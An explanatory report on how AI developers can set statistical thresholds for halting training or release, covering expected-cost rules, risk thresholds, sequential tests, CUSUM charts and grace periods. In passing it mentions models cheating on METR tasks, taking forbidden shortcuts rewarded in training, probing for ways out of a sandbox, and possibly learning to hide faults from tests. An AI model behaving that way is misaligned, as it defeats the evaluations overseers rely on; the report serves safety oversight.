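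The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, explains that before release the developer must compare each risk with tiers it has set in advance, work out how far its safeguards reduce the risk, and quantify a safety margin that allows for gaps and limitations in the evaluations and for possible safeguard failures.

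Poor elicitation is one such gap. Suppose it lowers the average score of dangerous models from 2 to 1.5 in the precise test. If the developer keeps its threshold at 0.60, it will miss 18% of dangerous models instead of 8%. The best threshold drops to 0.22, which brings missed halts down to 10% but raises false halts to 41%. To choose the new threshold, the developer has to estimate this bias, for example with a positive control.

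Estimates of how well safeguards work need a margin for error because small mistakes in them can have large effects. If a developer believes its filters stop 99% of attacks but they actually stop 95%, five times as many attacks get through as it expected.

A model can also improve between tests. The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. It also calls for lighter evaluations at set points, which a developer can define by time, training computation, stage of development or access to users. The further apart these points are, the more margin the developer needs, because the model has more room to pass from safe to dangerous between tests. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) reports in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*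 that OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations every time effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's every time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's every time it grew sixfold.

### Alert thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Developers can also set a lower alert threshold, at which they look more closely or warn someone but don't yet halt. Hastings-Woodhouse describes company frameworks in which certain abilities trigger stricter safeguards, a halt, or a report to an internal body or the government. For a hypothetical AI project under US government control, she recommends a significant buffer between the abilities that technical staff must report and those that would pause the work. Under the EU Code, the results of a light evaluation can lead to a deeper one.

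The expected-cost rule supports having two lines, a lower one for extra testing and a higher one for halting. If a week of extra testing costs a tenth as much as a false halt and would reliably reveal the danger, testing becomes worthwhile when the probability of danger reaches 0.5%, compared with 4.8% for a halt. Other industries also use two limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics find this standard vague and think it can stifle innovation.

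With a "cannot rule out" trigger, the size of the margin depends on the quality of the test. The developer names a dangerous level of ability and halts unless the result would be very unlikely for a model at that level. In the invented test with 20 software flaws, a model is dangerous once it can exploit 80% of such flaws. A model at exactly that level would exploit 12 or fewer of the 20 only 3% of the time, and 13 or fewer 9% of the time. With the usual 5% cutoff, a score of 12 rules out the dangerous level and a score of 13 triggers a halt. A developer that halts only on proof of danger would wait for a perfect score of 20, because a model at exactly the dangerous level would reach 19 or 20 about 7% of the time, which is above the cutoff.

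The two rules also give developers different incentives to test. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, expanding the test to 200 flaws raises the trigger from 65% of the flaws to about 75%, so the developer avoids some false halts. If it shrinks the test to a single flaw, it has to halt whatever the result, because a model at the dangerous level would fail one time in five, and even a failure therefore can't rule out danger. When halting requires proof of danger, by contrast, a developer can avoid halts by testing less.

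A "cannot rule out" trigger is easier to apply than the expected-cost rule because it doesn't require an estimate of how many models are dangerous. However, someone still has to choose the 5% cutoff, and the cutoff should be lower when the danger is more severe. "Cannot rule out" is also less precise when the decision rests partly on expert judgement, as OpenAI's August decision about Astra did, because experts can disagree about how unlikely a danger must be before they rule it out.

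Outsiders can calculate a margin only if they know both the dangerous level and the score that triggers a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse found in September 2025 that only xAI's framework named the benchmarks it would use, and that xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response. Anthropic had not specified the abilities that would put a model in its next safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. If her account is right, outsiders could not calculate a margin from any major company's framework at the time. The companies may still have used margins internally.

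### Unknown probabilities and unlimited losses

The expected-cost rule requires the developer to know, before the test, how likely a model is to be dangerous, and nobody has good data on this. Koessler and colleagues point out that AI has caused few incidents, so risk estimates rely on risk models and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The table shows how the best threshold in the example changes with the starting estimate.

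| Share of models assumed dangerous | Threshold, standard deviation 1 | Threshold, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.80 | 4.20 |
| 5% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 30% | −0.07 | −3.30 |

Two people who put the share at 1% and 30% would set thresholds 1.9 points apart with the precise test and 7.5 points apart with the noisy one. Doubling the noise quadruples the gap between their thresholds. The noisier the test, the more the developer's threshold depends on its prior opinion of the share.

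The developer can partly avoid the problem by working backwards from a test score to the share of dangerous models that would justify a halt. Suppose a model scores 1.2 on the precise test. Halting is then the better choice if the developer believed beforehand that more than about 3% of such models were dangerous. Its staff don't have to agree whether the true figure is 10% or 30%, because both lead to a halt. They need to settle the question only if some of them seriously believe the figure is below 3%.

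The threshold is harder to set when the possible loss has no clear limit. As M grows, F/(F + M) approaches zero, and eventually any chance of danger would require a halt. Raising M from 20 to 200 times F moves the threshold in the precise test from 0.60 to −0.55, where the developer halts 71% of safe models. In the noisy test, the threshold drops to −5.20 and the developer halts more than 99% of them. When the possible loss is this large, the noisy test has almost no influence on the decision, and a developer that wants to continue needs a better test or a way to limit the damage.

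If M were infinite, the rule would give no useful answer. It would forbid all work that carried any risk of catastrophe, but a halt could carry some risk of catastrophe too, for example by delaying research on defences. Both choices would then have infinite expected losses, which can't be meaningfully compared.

Regulators in other fields set a small but nonzero probability of very large accidents that they will accept. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit under which the acceptable yearly probability is 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100. A tenfold increase in deaths thus cuts the acceptable probability by a factor of 100, whereas a rule based only on expected deaths would cut it by a factor of 10. But regulators disagree on the right level, and the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people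 ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries.

### The cost of delay

F can also be very large. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues that delaying AI far more capable than humans would let many people die. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects such AI to make it possible to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

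Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If everyone faced the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for life, they would have about 1,400 years left. Let x be the probability that launching the AI kills everyone. Launching it immediately gives people more expected years than never launching it if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

This is the expected-cost rule with different values for the two errors. Never launching a safe system loses each person 1,360 years of life, so F = 1,360. Launching a deadly one loses 40 years, so M = 40. The cutoff, F/(F + M), is then 97%, compared with 4.8% in the earlier example. It depends heavily on how much AI would extend people's lives. If AI added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

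The 97% figure has little bearing on most halts, because it compares launching now with never launching. A halt usually delays work, and a delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger enough. In Bostrom's model, 1 in 40 people dies each year before the launch. By a rough calculation from his figures, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to below about 18%. This overstates the deaths during a short delay, since the actual rate of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 1 in 130 people a year. At that rate, cutting the risk to below 19.4% would be enough.

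Bostrom's timing calculations also favour some delay in many cases. When the initial risk is low, he usually recommends launching as soon as possible. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and it is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but steady progress. Faster research soon lowers the risk, so a long wait is unnecessary, while waiting achieves little if research hardly advances. He expects the fastest progress just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly, so he often recommends a pause of months or a few years at that point. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

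In one version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is. The probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and a safety test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. The average risk is 50% before testing, about 20% after a single pass, and about 80% after a single failure. Bostrom finds that the best plan is to launch earlier when tests go well and later when they go badly, because a date fixed in advance can't be adjusted to the evidence. His argument about the harm of delay therefore supports a form of halt threshold, provided that decision-makers let the results change their decision.

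Bostrom's conclusions about how long to wait are less secure because they depend on whose interests count. He notes that very long delays can be best if future generations matter and the delay makes extinction less likely. People who dislike gambling with their lives would also wait longer. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once.

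### From acceptable risk to a test score

A developer that follows the expected-cost rule has to put lives, money and lost time on a single scale. Many safety regulators instead set a risk threshold, the highest probability they will accept for a given harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely must have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour.

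Koessler and colleagues distinguish direct and indirect use of risk thresholds for AI. In direct use, the developer estimates a particular model's risk and compares it with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again. In indirect use, the developer works out beforehand which level of ability would push the risk over the threshold, sets that level as its capability threshold, and then tests only for ability.

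Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model enables a major attack on a power grid. It thinks 50 groups a year would try. Each group would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding with a model that exploits 12 of the 20 flaws in the developer's test, and a 1 in 10,000 chance with one that exploits 16. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 2,000 at a score of 12 and 1 in 200 at a score of 16, so the capability threshold has to lie between those scores. If 500 groups tried, even a score of 12 would exceed the accepted risk.

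Because risk estimates like these can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which developers would then rely on for their decisions. Risk estimates would also inform those decisions without determining them. For instance, a company whose model exceeded a risk threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests.

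Indirect use moves the argument about risk to a time when no particular release is at stake, though the risk remains uncertain. Settling the acceptable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after a bad result, that the risk was acceptable all along, but the company can still lower its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues would also let it keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient if the capability brings large benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. This is reasonable while estimates are poor, but it gives the company a lot of room to avoid a halt.

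Risk thresholds also put different dangers on a common scale. Koessler and colleagues believed that AI companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm and neglected how likely the harm was. This can make capability thresholds too strict, for example if few attackers could get access to the model. A "cannot rule out" trigger has the same weakness when it concerns only ability. A common scale also shows how separate risks add up. US space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. A developer that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk for each of ten dangers accepts about 1 in 1,000 overall.

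### When a precise line drifts from the danger

A capability threshold expressed as a score is easy to check, but the score may stop tracking the danger. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and asked them about red lines, defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. The researchers disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems in implementing them.

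A forecasting researcher at a non-profit said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying danger, in this case AI that rapidly improves itself. Others thought that compliance would be extremely difficult to verify, or that a line set too early would block useful work while one set too late would be useless. A former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed thresholds.

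These interviews are better evidence of which problems exist than of how many researchers worry about them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. The sample was not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. Field and colleagues did not report how many participants raised the problem of precise definitions.

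Suppose developers in the worked example start training their models on tasks like those in the precise test, and the average score of safe models drifts up from 0 to 1 although they become no more dangerous. A threshold fixed at 0.60 would then halt 66% of safe models instead of 27%. Developers could revise the threshold to correct for this, but they might also weaken it for convenience. The EU Code requires developers to record how and why they change their safety frameworks, which at least makes such changes easier to trace.

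One proposal sets a precise line for AI that speeds up AI research. Developers would halt when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. OpenAI's framework instead treats a fivefold speed-up in AI progress, sustained for several months, as one sign that a model has reached the Critical level in this area. It is unclear how to measure such a speed-up, and six months of it would bring two and a half years' worth of progress before the halt began.

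METR's June 2026 results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how this would work. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, and the proposal assumes that the time horizon doubles about every three and a half months. The table shows how long it would take to reach 330 hours from each of METR's estimates.

| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | Time until 330 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 17 months |
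| Left out | 71 hours | 8 months |
| As successes | over 270 hours | 1 month at most |

The choice of scoring rule changes the date of the halt by more than a year. If METR counted cheating as failure, a "cannot rule out" trigger would not have led to a halt in June, because the upper end of the 95% confidence interval was 40 hours. If METR excluded the cheating attempts, the same trigger would have required an immediate halt, because the interval extended far beyond 330 hours.

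The proposal improves on wording that nobody can measure, and it would make a useful early warning. To serve as a halt threshold, it would need a fixed scoring rule, many more tasks that take people weeks or months, and a rule for treating the remaining uncertainty. If the error stayed proportionally as large as in METR's standard estimate, a developer that halts when it cannot rule out a two-month horizon would stop at an estimate of about 93 hours. A developer that waits for proof of a two-month horizon would continue until the estimate reached about 750 hours, more than ten months of development later.

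## Testing the same model many times

The cost rule in the previous section sets a line for a single decision, but a long training run has many review points, and a noisy result at any of them can halt a safe model. If a safe model has a 5% chance of a false halt at each of twelve independent reviews, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. In the previous section's main example, where the best line halts 27% of safe models, that chance would be 98%.

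The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the reviews, which leaves 0.42% for each. In the precise test of that example, safe models score 0 on average, dangerous ones score 2, and the standard deviation is 1. Cutting the false-halt rate from 5% to 0.42% raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.64 and the share of dangerous models missed at each review from 36% to 74%. It would then take almost four reviews on average to halt a dangerous model, up from about one and a half.

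Much of this loss comes from judging each result alone. Statisticians in manufacturing and medicine have developed methods that combine the evidence as it arrives.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s for quality control in factories. It compares two hypotheses, and the tester decides after every observation whether to stop. Applied to harmful actions by an AI model, it works as follows:

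1. The developer chooses a harm rate that it considers safe and one that it considers dangerous. It also chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false halt, and β, the acceptable chance of a missed one.
2. It starts with a ratio of 1. After each test run, it multiplies the ratio by the probability of that result at the dangerous rate, divided by its probability at the safe rate.
3. It halts if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, clears the model if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise runs another test.

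Suppose the safe rate is 1%, the dangerous rate is 5%, and α and β are both 5%. The boundaries are then 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. A harmful run multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and a clean one by 0.95/0.99 = 0.96. Two harmful runs at the start bring the ratio to 25, which halts the work. Without any harmful runs, the ratio reaches the lower boundary after ln 19/ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4 runs, so 72 clean runs in a row clear the model.

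| Harmful runs so far | Halt if they occur within the first | Clear the model after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 clean runs |
| 1 | – | 111 clean runs |
| 2 | 8 runs | 150 clean runs |
| 3 | 48 runs | 189 clean runs |

On average, the test takes roughly 110 runs to decide on a model with a harm rate of 1% and nearly 80 on one with a rate of 5%. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 181 runs. The actual false-halt rate is only about 3%, because a harmful run usually raises the ratio well above 19.

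Looser error limits make the test shorter. A plan published by Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, allows a 10% chance of a false halt and a 20% chance of a missed one, and accepts a batch of products after 37 clean units. The test takes longer when the harm is rarer. At the original error limits, the developer needs 734 clean runs to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

Models whose true rate falls between the two chosen rates are the hardest to judge. If the true rate is 2.5%, the test takes about 160 runs on average and is almost as likely to halt the model as to clear it. The developer has to choose the two rates so that it would accept either decision for a model between them.

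*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents to check whether their success rate has dropped below an acceptable level. It estimates that a fixed-size test would need about 109 runs. *ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to decide how many answers to sample from a language model. No other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average than Wald's at either of the two chosen rates, but this holds only if the observations are independent and come from the same distribution.

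### Cumulative sum charts

A model changes during training, and a long clean record can hide a later change. If a developer kept multiplying the ratio through 200 clean runs, the ratio would fall to about 0.0003. The model would then have to cause harm in seven consecutive runs before the ratio reached 19.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoids this by never letting good results build up credit. After each review, the developer adds the new result x to a running total S, subtracts an allowance k, and resets the total to zero if it is negative:

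S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k)

S triggers an alarm when it reaches a limit h. The inputs are the results, their normal average and spread, and the values of k and h. Developers usually set k to half the size of the shift they want to detect.

Suppose a safe model's results average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 1. It sets k at 0.5 and h at 4.1. If the next eight results are 0.9, 1.3, 0.4, 1.6, 1.1, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.5, the total goes from 0.4 to 1.2, 1.1, 2.2, 2.8, 3.7, 4.0 and finally 5.0, which triggers the alarm even though none of the results would be remarkable alone.

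The usual measure of a chart's speed is its average run length, the expected number of samples before an alarm. SAS, a maker of statistical software, advises choosing h and k so that the average run length is large while the process is on target and small after a shift. The table compares the chart with a threshold applied to each result separately. Both are set to give a false alarm once in about 370 reviews.

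| Rise in the average result | Reviews until alarm, CUSUM | Reviews until alarm, each result judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 8.6 | 27 |
| 2 standard deviations | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The chart detects a small, lasting deterioration much faster but a large jump slightly more slowly, so a developer worried about both can also set a high line for single results. Over the first twelve reviews, the chart would have roughly a 2% chance of a false alarm. The average wait for a false alarm is 370 reviews, but many come sooner. In a simulation by the software company SigmaXL with the same average, half came within 255 reviews.

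A CUSUM needs a correct baseline and independent results. If the model's true average is 0.3 when the developer thinks it is 0, false alarms will come much sooner. When both conditions hold, no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay. *SafeDream* (2026) cites this property as its reason for using the method, which it applies to conversations in which a user breaks down a model's safeguards over several messages, each only slightly suspicious.

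Applications to training are rarer. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) used CUSUM on checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, to find when the model began to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This shows that the calculation works on checkpoint data, but it provides little evidence about how quickly the method would detect a dangerous change while training was in progress.

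### Stopping boundaries from clinical trials

Doctors running a clinical trial want to stop early if a treatment clearly works or does harm, but each check of the data adds a chance of error. If they check five times and use the ordinary 5% standard each time, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%. This is less than the 23% for five independent tests because each check includes all the earlier data.

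An interim boundary spreads the total error allowance over the looks. The developer or doctor chooses the allowance and the number and spacing of the looks, and the boundary gives a critical value for each look. At every look, they calculate how many standard errors the accumulated result lies from the safe level, and stop if the distance exceeds the critical value. Two common boundaries are Pocock's, which uses the same critical value throughout, and O'Brien and Fleming's, which starts with a very high critical value and lowers it at each later look. The table gives the critical values for both, with five equally spaced looks and a total allowance of 5%, counting errors in both directions.

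| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

With a single look at the end, using all the data, the critical value would be 1.96. If a model is dangerous enough that this single look would catch it 90% of the time, Pocock's boundary has a 17% chance of halting it at the first look, and O'Brien and Fleming's has a 0.1% chance. To keep a 90% chance of catching the model across all looks, the developer must plan for 21% more data with Pocock's boundary but only 3% more with O'Brien and Fleming's.

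Trial statisticians often prefer O'Brien and Fleming's boundary because it rarely ends a promising trial because of a chance result. For an AI developer, early halts are often useful, since a danger missed at one look can do harm before the next. When a missed halt would do much more harm than a false one, Pocock's boundary usually fits better, even though it requires more data.

Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's approach to the evaluation records of 206 models that handle images and text. Their procedure adds examples in batches of 100 and stops when the score estimate is precise enough. Accepting a margin of 2.5 points either way reduced testing by 80%. In another experiment, they stopped testing a model once its score was confidently below 60 or known to within 2 points. This used 30% of the examples and discarded 86 models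 early.

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of models. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. The comparison somewhat favors the sequential method, which could continue through the whole benchmark of about 14,400 examples when two models were close. All of these tests measured ordinary abilities, where a wrong answer does little harm. Arviv and colleagues say the method requires independent observations, a test statistic that roughly follows a bell curve, and a number of looks at the data fixed in advance. A developer that adds reviews after a worrying result violates the last condition.

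### Tests that allow constant checking

Always-valid tests don't require evaluators to decide in advance how many times they will check the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of reforms in statistics, describes such a test as a bet against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are then evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Wald's ratio is such a bet. If the model's harm rate is 1%, each test run has a 1% chance of showing harm, which multiplies the bettor's money by 5, and a 99% chance of showing none, which multiplies it by 0.95/0.99. The average multiplier is 0.05 + 0.95 = 1, so the game is fair. A bettor who starts a fair game with 1 dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A developer that halts when the ratio reaches 1/α = 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false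 halt, however often it checks and whenever it stops. A developer that keeps checking an ordinary p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model is safe, is certain to make a false halt eventually.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) describe the closest published application to a safety audit. Their method lets an auditor search for weaknesses by choosing each case based on the previous answers. It tests whether the system performs acceptably on every subgroup that makes up at least 5% of its inputs. They planted a weakness in chemistry questions and repeated each simulation 100 times with α at 5%. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. Automated auditors that had to search for it needed more, but still did much better than those following a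 fixed plan.

They also audited a system that extracts information about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the audit's standard of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The searching auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and found agreement below the standard.

Passing a system takes longer than failing it. Zhou and colleagues proved that no always-valid test can usefully certify a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance, because the auditor might still find a weakness. Auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness. An always-valid test can therefore justify a quick halt, but a pass is only as reliable as the auditor's ability to find failures.

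Bayesian stopping rules are another way to end a test early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends testing until the estimate is precise enough, and argues that the reason for stopping does not affect a Bayesian conclusion. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that a related claim about the Bayes factor, a Bayesian measure of evidence, holds only under specific conditions. This matters for a halt threshold because a Bayesian estimate of how likely the danger is does not by itself limit how often the developer will halt falsely.

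Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026 and mainly concerns cheaper benchmarks, single conversations or audits of a finished model. There is very little evidence on how these tests perform as halt rules during a large training run.

### When checkpoints are related

Each checkpoint in a training run is a further-trained version of the one before. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compares ten checkpoints from a single run and cautions that neighbouring checkpoints share a history and that repeated measurements on them are not independent.

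This changes the 46% figure from the start of the section. If the same error affected all twelve reviews equally, for instance because an unlucky choice of tasks raised every score, the chance of any false halt would stay at 5%, but the later reviews would add no protection. A test that misses 36% of dangerous models at each review would still miss 36% after three reviews, compared with 5% if the errors were independent. Real training runs fall somewhere between these extremes.

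Partial dependence is a particular problem for methods that add up evidence, because they count related results as separate pieces of information. The sum of ten independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 3.2. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step, the sum's standard deviation rises to 5.1. A CUSUM designed for independent errors will therefore give false alarms too often. Wald's test can clear a model too early. Suppose the 72 clean runs that clear a model come from twelve families of six similar tasks, with a correlation of 0.2 within each family. By the correction that Kaur uses for related prompts, they are worth about 36 independent runs. That many would lower the ratio only to 0.23, well above the 0.053 needed to clear the model.

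*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a chart, based on always-valid tests, that monitors a model's output word by word. Because each value depends on the ones before, the formal limit on false alarms no longer strictly applies. Resetting the running total to zero makes changes easier to detect but weakens the guarantee further.

Researchers disagree about how closely checkpoint scores are related. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the noise between checkpoints by assuming that their scores are independent and follow a bell curve. *MaP* (2025) found sharp drops and surges in scores even late in training, and steadier scores when it merged four to eight checkpoints into one model. Merging would be risky for a safety test, because employees and users won't work with the merged model. Some of the fluctuation may also reflect real changes in the model.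 If a model is dangerous at one checkpoint and safe at the next, halting at the first is still correct.

Dividing the error allowance equally among the reviews limits the overall chance of a false halt no matter how the reviews' results depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This is the main argument for the correction, which wastes a lot of information.

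### When the model or the test changes

Wald's test and most always-valid tests measure one fixed model. *CELEUS* (2026), an always-valid method for evaluating language models, requires the developer to fix the model before drawing the test examples. Results from different checkpoints should not go into the same ratio. A developer can freeze each checkpoint, run Wald's test on it, and use a CUSUM to track the results across checkpoints.

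The chance of at least one false halt grows with each separate test. In the example with harm rates of 1% and 5%, twelve independent tests would produce at least one false halt about 30% of the time. To keep the total below 5%, the developer can set α at 0.42% for each test, which raises the upper boundary from 19 to 228. Clearing a safe model then takes 73 clean runs instead of 72, but halting a dangerous one at the start takes four harmful runs in a row instead of two. Slower detection of dangerous models is almost the only drawback of the stricter setting, so a developer that fears missed halts more than false ones may reasonably accept a total well above 5%.

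A CUSUM allows for changes in the model, but only while its baseline stays valid. New tools, instructions or training methods can change a model's scores without making it more dangerous. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that after detecting a change, developers may have to suspend the old calibration and rebuild it. The new baseline needs its own safety check, because if the model is already dangerous, its results will count as normal.

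Reusing the same test set creates a further bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training with reinforcement learning, describes choosing checkpoints by their scores on 36 questions, where the 95% margin of error is about 16 points. When the team retested on 500 samples, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points. The top checkpoint still ranked first, but the differences between neighbouring checkpoints had been smaller than the noise.

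Repeated testing can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a developer tests twelve checkpoints on 50 dangerous tasks, each checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each task, and the developer releases the one with the lowest score. If the errors are independent, that score will on average be about 11.5 percentage points below the true rate of 50%. The developer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new tasks.

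Developers have a greater need for fresh tasks when the model has been trained to do well on the old ones. *SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for adapting a model to one subject after another, checks the refusal rate on the same 200 harmful prompts after each stage. If the rate falls too far below the starting level, it runs 200 steps of extra safety training. A false alarm leads only to that short repair, so a simple fixed threshold is defensible. The repair trains on a separate set of examples, but anyone who adjusts the method until the 200 prompts give good results is still fitting it to them. A developer that plans twelve reviews needs enough unseen tasks for all twelve. Experts may have to write each task for dangerous abilities by hand, so the supply can run out before training ends.

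## Grace periods: telling a setback from a failure

The sequential tests in the previous section show when the evidence is strong enough for a halt, but not why a result was bad, and the right response often depends on the cause. A broken scoring program needs repair, whereas a developer may have to abandon a model that keeps looking for ways out of its sandbox. The developer can use a grace period to find the cause.

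### What passes and what lasts

Part of a bad result may disappear after a retest or a repair, while the rest remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tolerates forbidden shortcuts in 5% of test runs, and a new model takes them in 12%. The developer investigates in three steps:

1. It runs the model on a much larger set of new tasks, and the rate drops to 10%. The original sample was unlucky by 2 points.
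2. Staff read the flagged runs and find that the scoring program counted some permitted actions as shortcuts. With correct scoring, the rate is 7%.
3. They discover that one training environment rewarded a certain kind of shortcut. They correct it, retrain the model and measure 4%.

Of the original 12 points, 8 were temporary and 4 are lasting, so the retrained model is within the limit. Five of the temporary points came from bad luck and bad scoring and were never real. The other 3 reflected a real training fault, which kept the model over the limit, at 7%, until the developer corrected it. Halting was therefore correct, even if the halt only had to last until the repair. A developer that records the whole episode as a false alarm will underrate its test.

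Staff can repeat a test to check whether a failure was bad luck, and investigate the failure to find faulty scoring or training faults. A stored model doesn't change, so waiting is useful only because staff need time to run new tests and read logs, and because reports from monitoring or outside testers may arrive late. If training continues during the wait, the next result describes a different model. A pass then doesn't show that the earlier failure was a fluke, because further training may have removed the fault or taught the model to hide it.

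### Requiring several failures in a row

Under a persistence rule, a developer halts work only after a model fails a set number of readings in a row, where a reading is one complete run of the test. Suppose a safe model fails one reading in five and a dangerous one fails nine in ten. A developer that halts at the first failure will halt 20% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones after one reading. If it requires three failures in a row and the readings are independent, by the third reading it will halt only 0.2³ = 0.8% of safe models, but also only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of dangerous ones.

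If testing continues, the developer will catch most of the remaining 27% of dangerous models. The share halted rises to 87% by the fifth reading and 95% by the sixth. On average, the rule takes 3.7 readings to halt a dangerous model, compared with 1.1 for a rule that halts at the first failure. The difference hardly matters if readings are an hour apart, but if they are a month apart, a dangerous model stays active about two and a half months longer.

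The table compares several rules that use up to four readings.

| Rule | Safe models halted | Dangerous models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in one reading | 20% | 90% |
| Two failures in two readings | 4% | 81% |
| Three failures in three readings | 0.8% | 73% |
| Two failures in three readings | 10% | 97% |
| Three failures in four readings | 2.7% | 95% |

Requiring three failures in four readings catches more dangerous models and halts fewer safe ones than requiring two in two, but takes more testing. A single pass also doesn't reset the count, as it does under any rule that requires consecutive failures. Suppose a model fails twice, passes once and fails twice more. In Wald's test, each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of danger by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each pass divides it by 8. The five readings together are about 51 times as likely from a dangerous model as from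 a safe one, but a developer that waits for three failures in a row would not halt.

Persistence rules work best for faults that show up in nearly every reading. If a dangerous model fails only half its readings, the chance of three failures in a row is 12.5%. Persistence rules are also unsuitable for verified capabilities. Once staff have confirmed that a model built a working exploit, later unsuccessful attempts don't remove the ability. Repeated tests could still show how reliably the model can do it.

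### When one fault spoils every reading

The drop from 20% to 0.8% assumes that the readings are independent. Suppose that for one model in ten, the developer uses a broken grader that fails every reading, and that a safe model's other failures are independent. A safe model can still fail one reading in five overall, but its chance of failing three in a row is now about 10%, because a broken grader fails all three. Even if the grader is broken for only one model in a hundred, the chance is 1.7%, about twice the original 0.8%.

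To detect a broken grader, the developer can run the same test on an older model it already considers safe. In the one-in-ten example, if the older model has the same failure rate and fails three readings in a row, the probability that the grader is broken is about 99%. The developer can also make a shared fault less likely by using different tasks and a separately written scoring program for the repeat readings.

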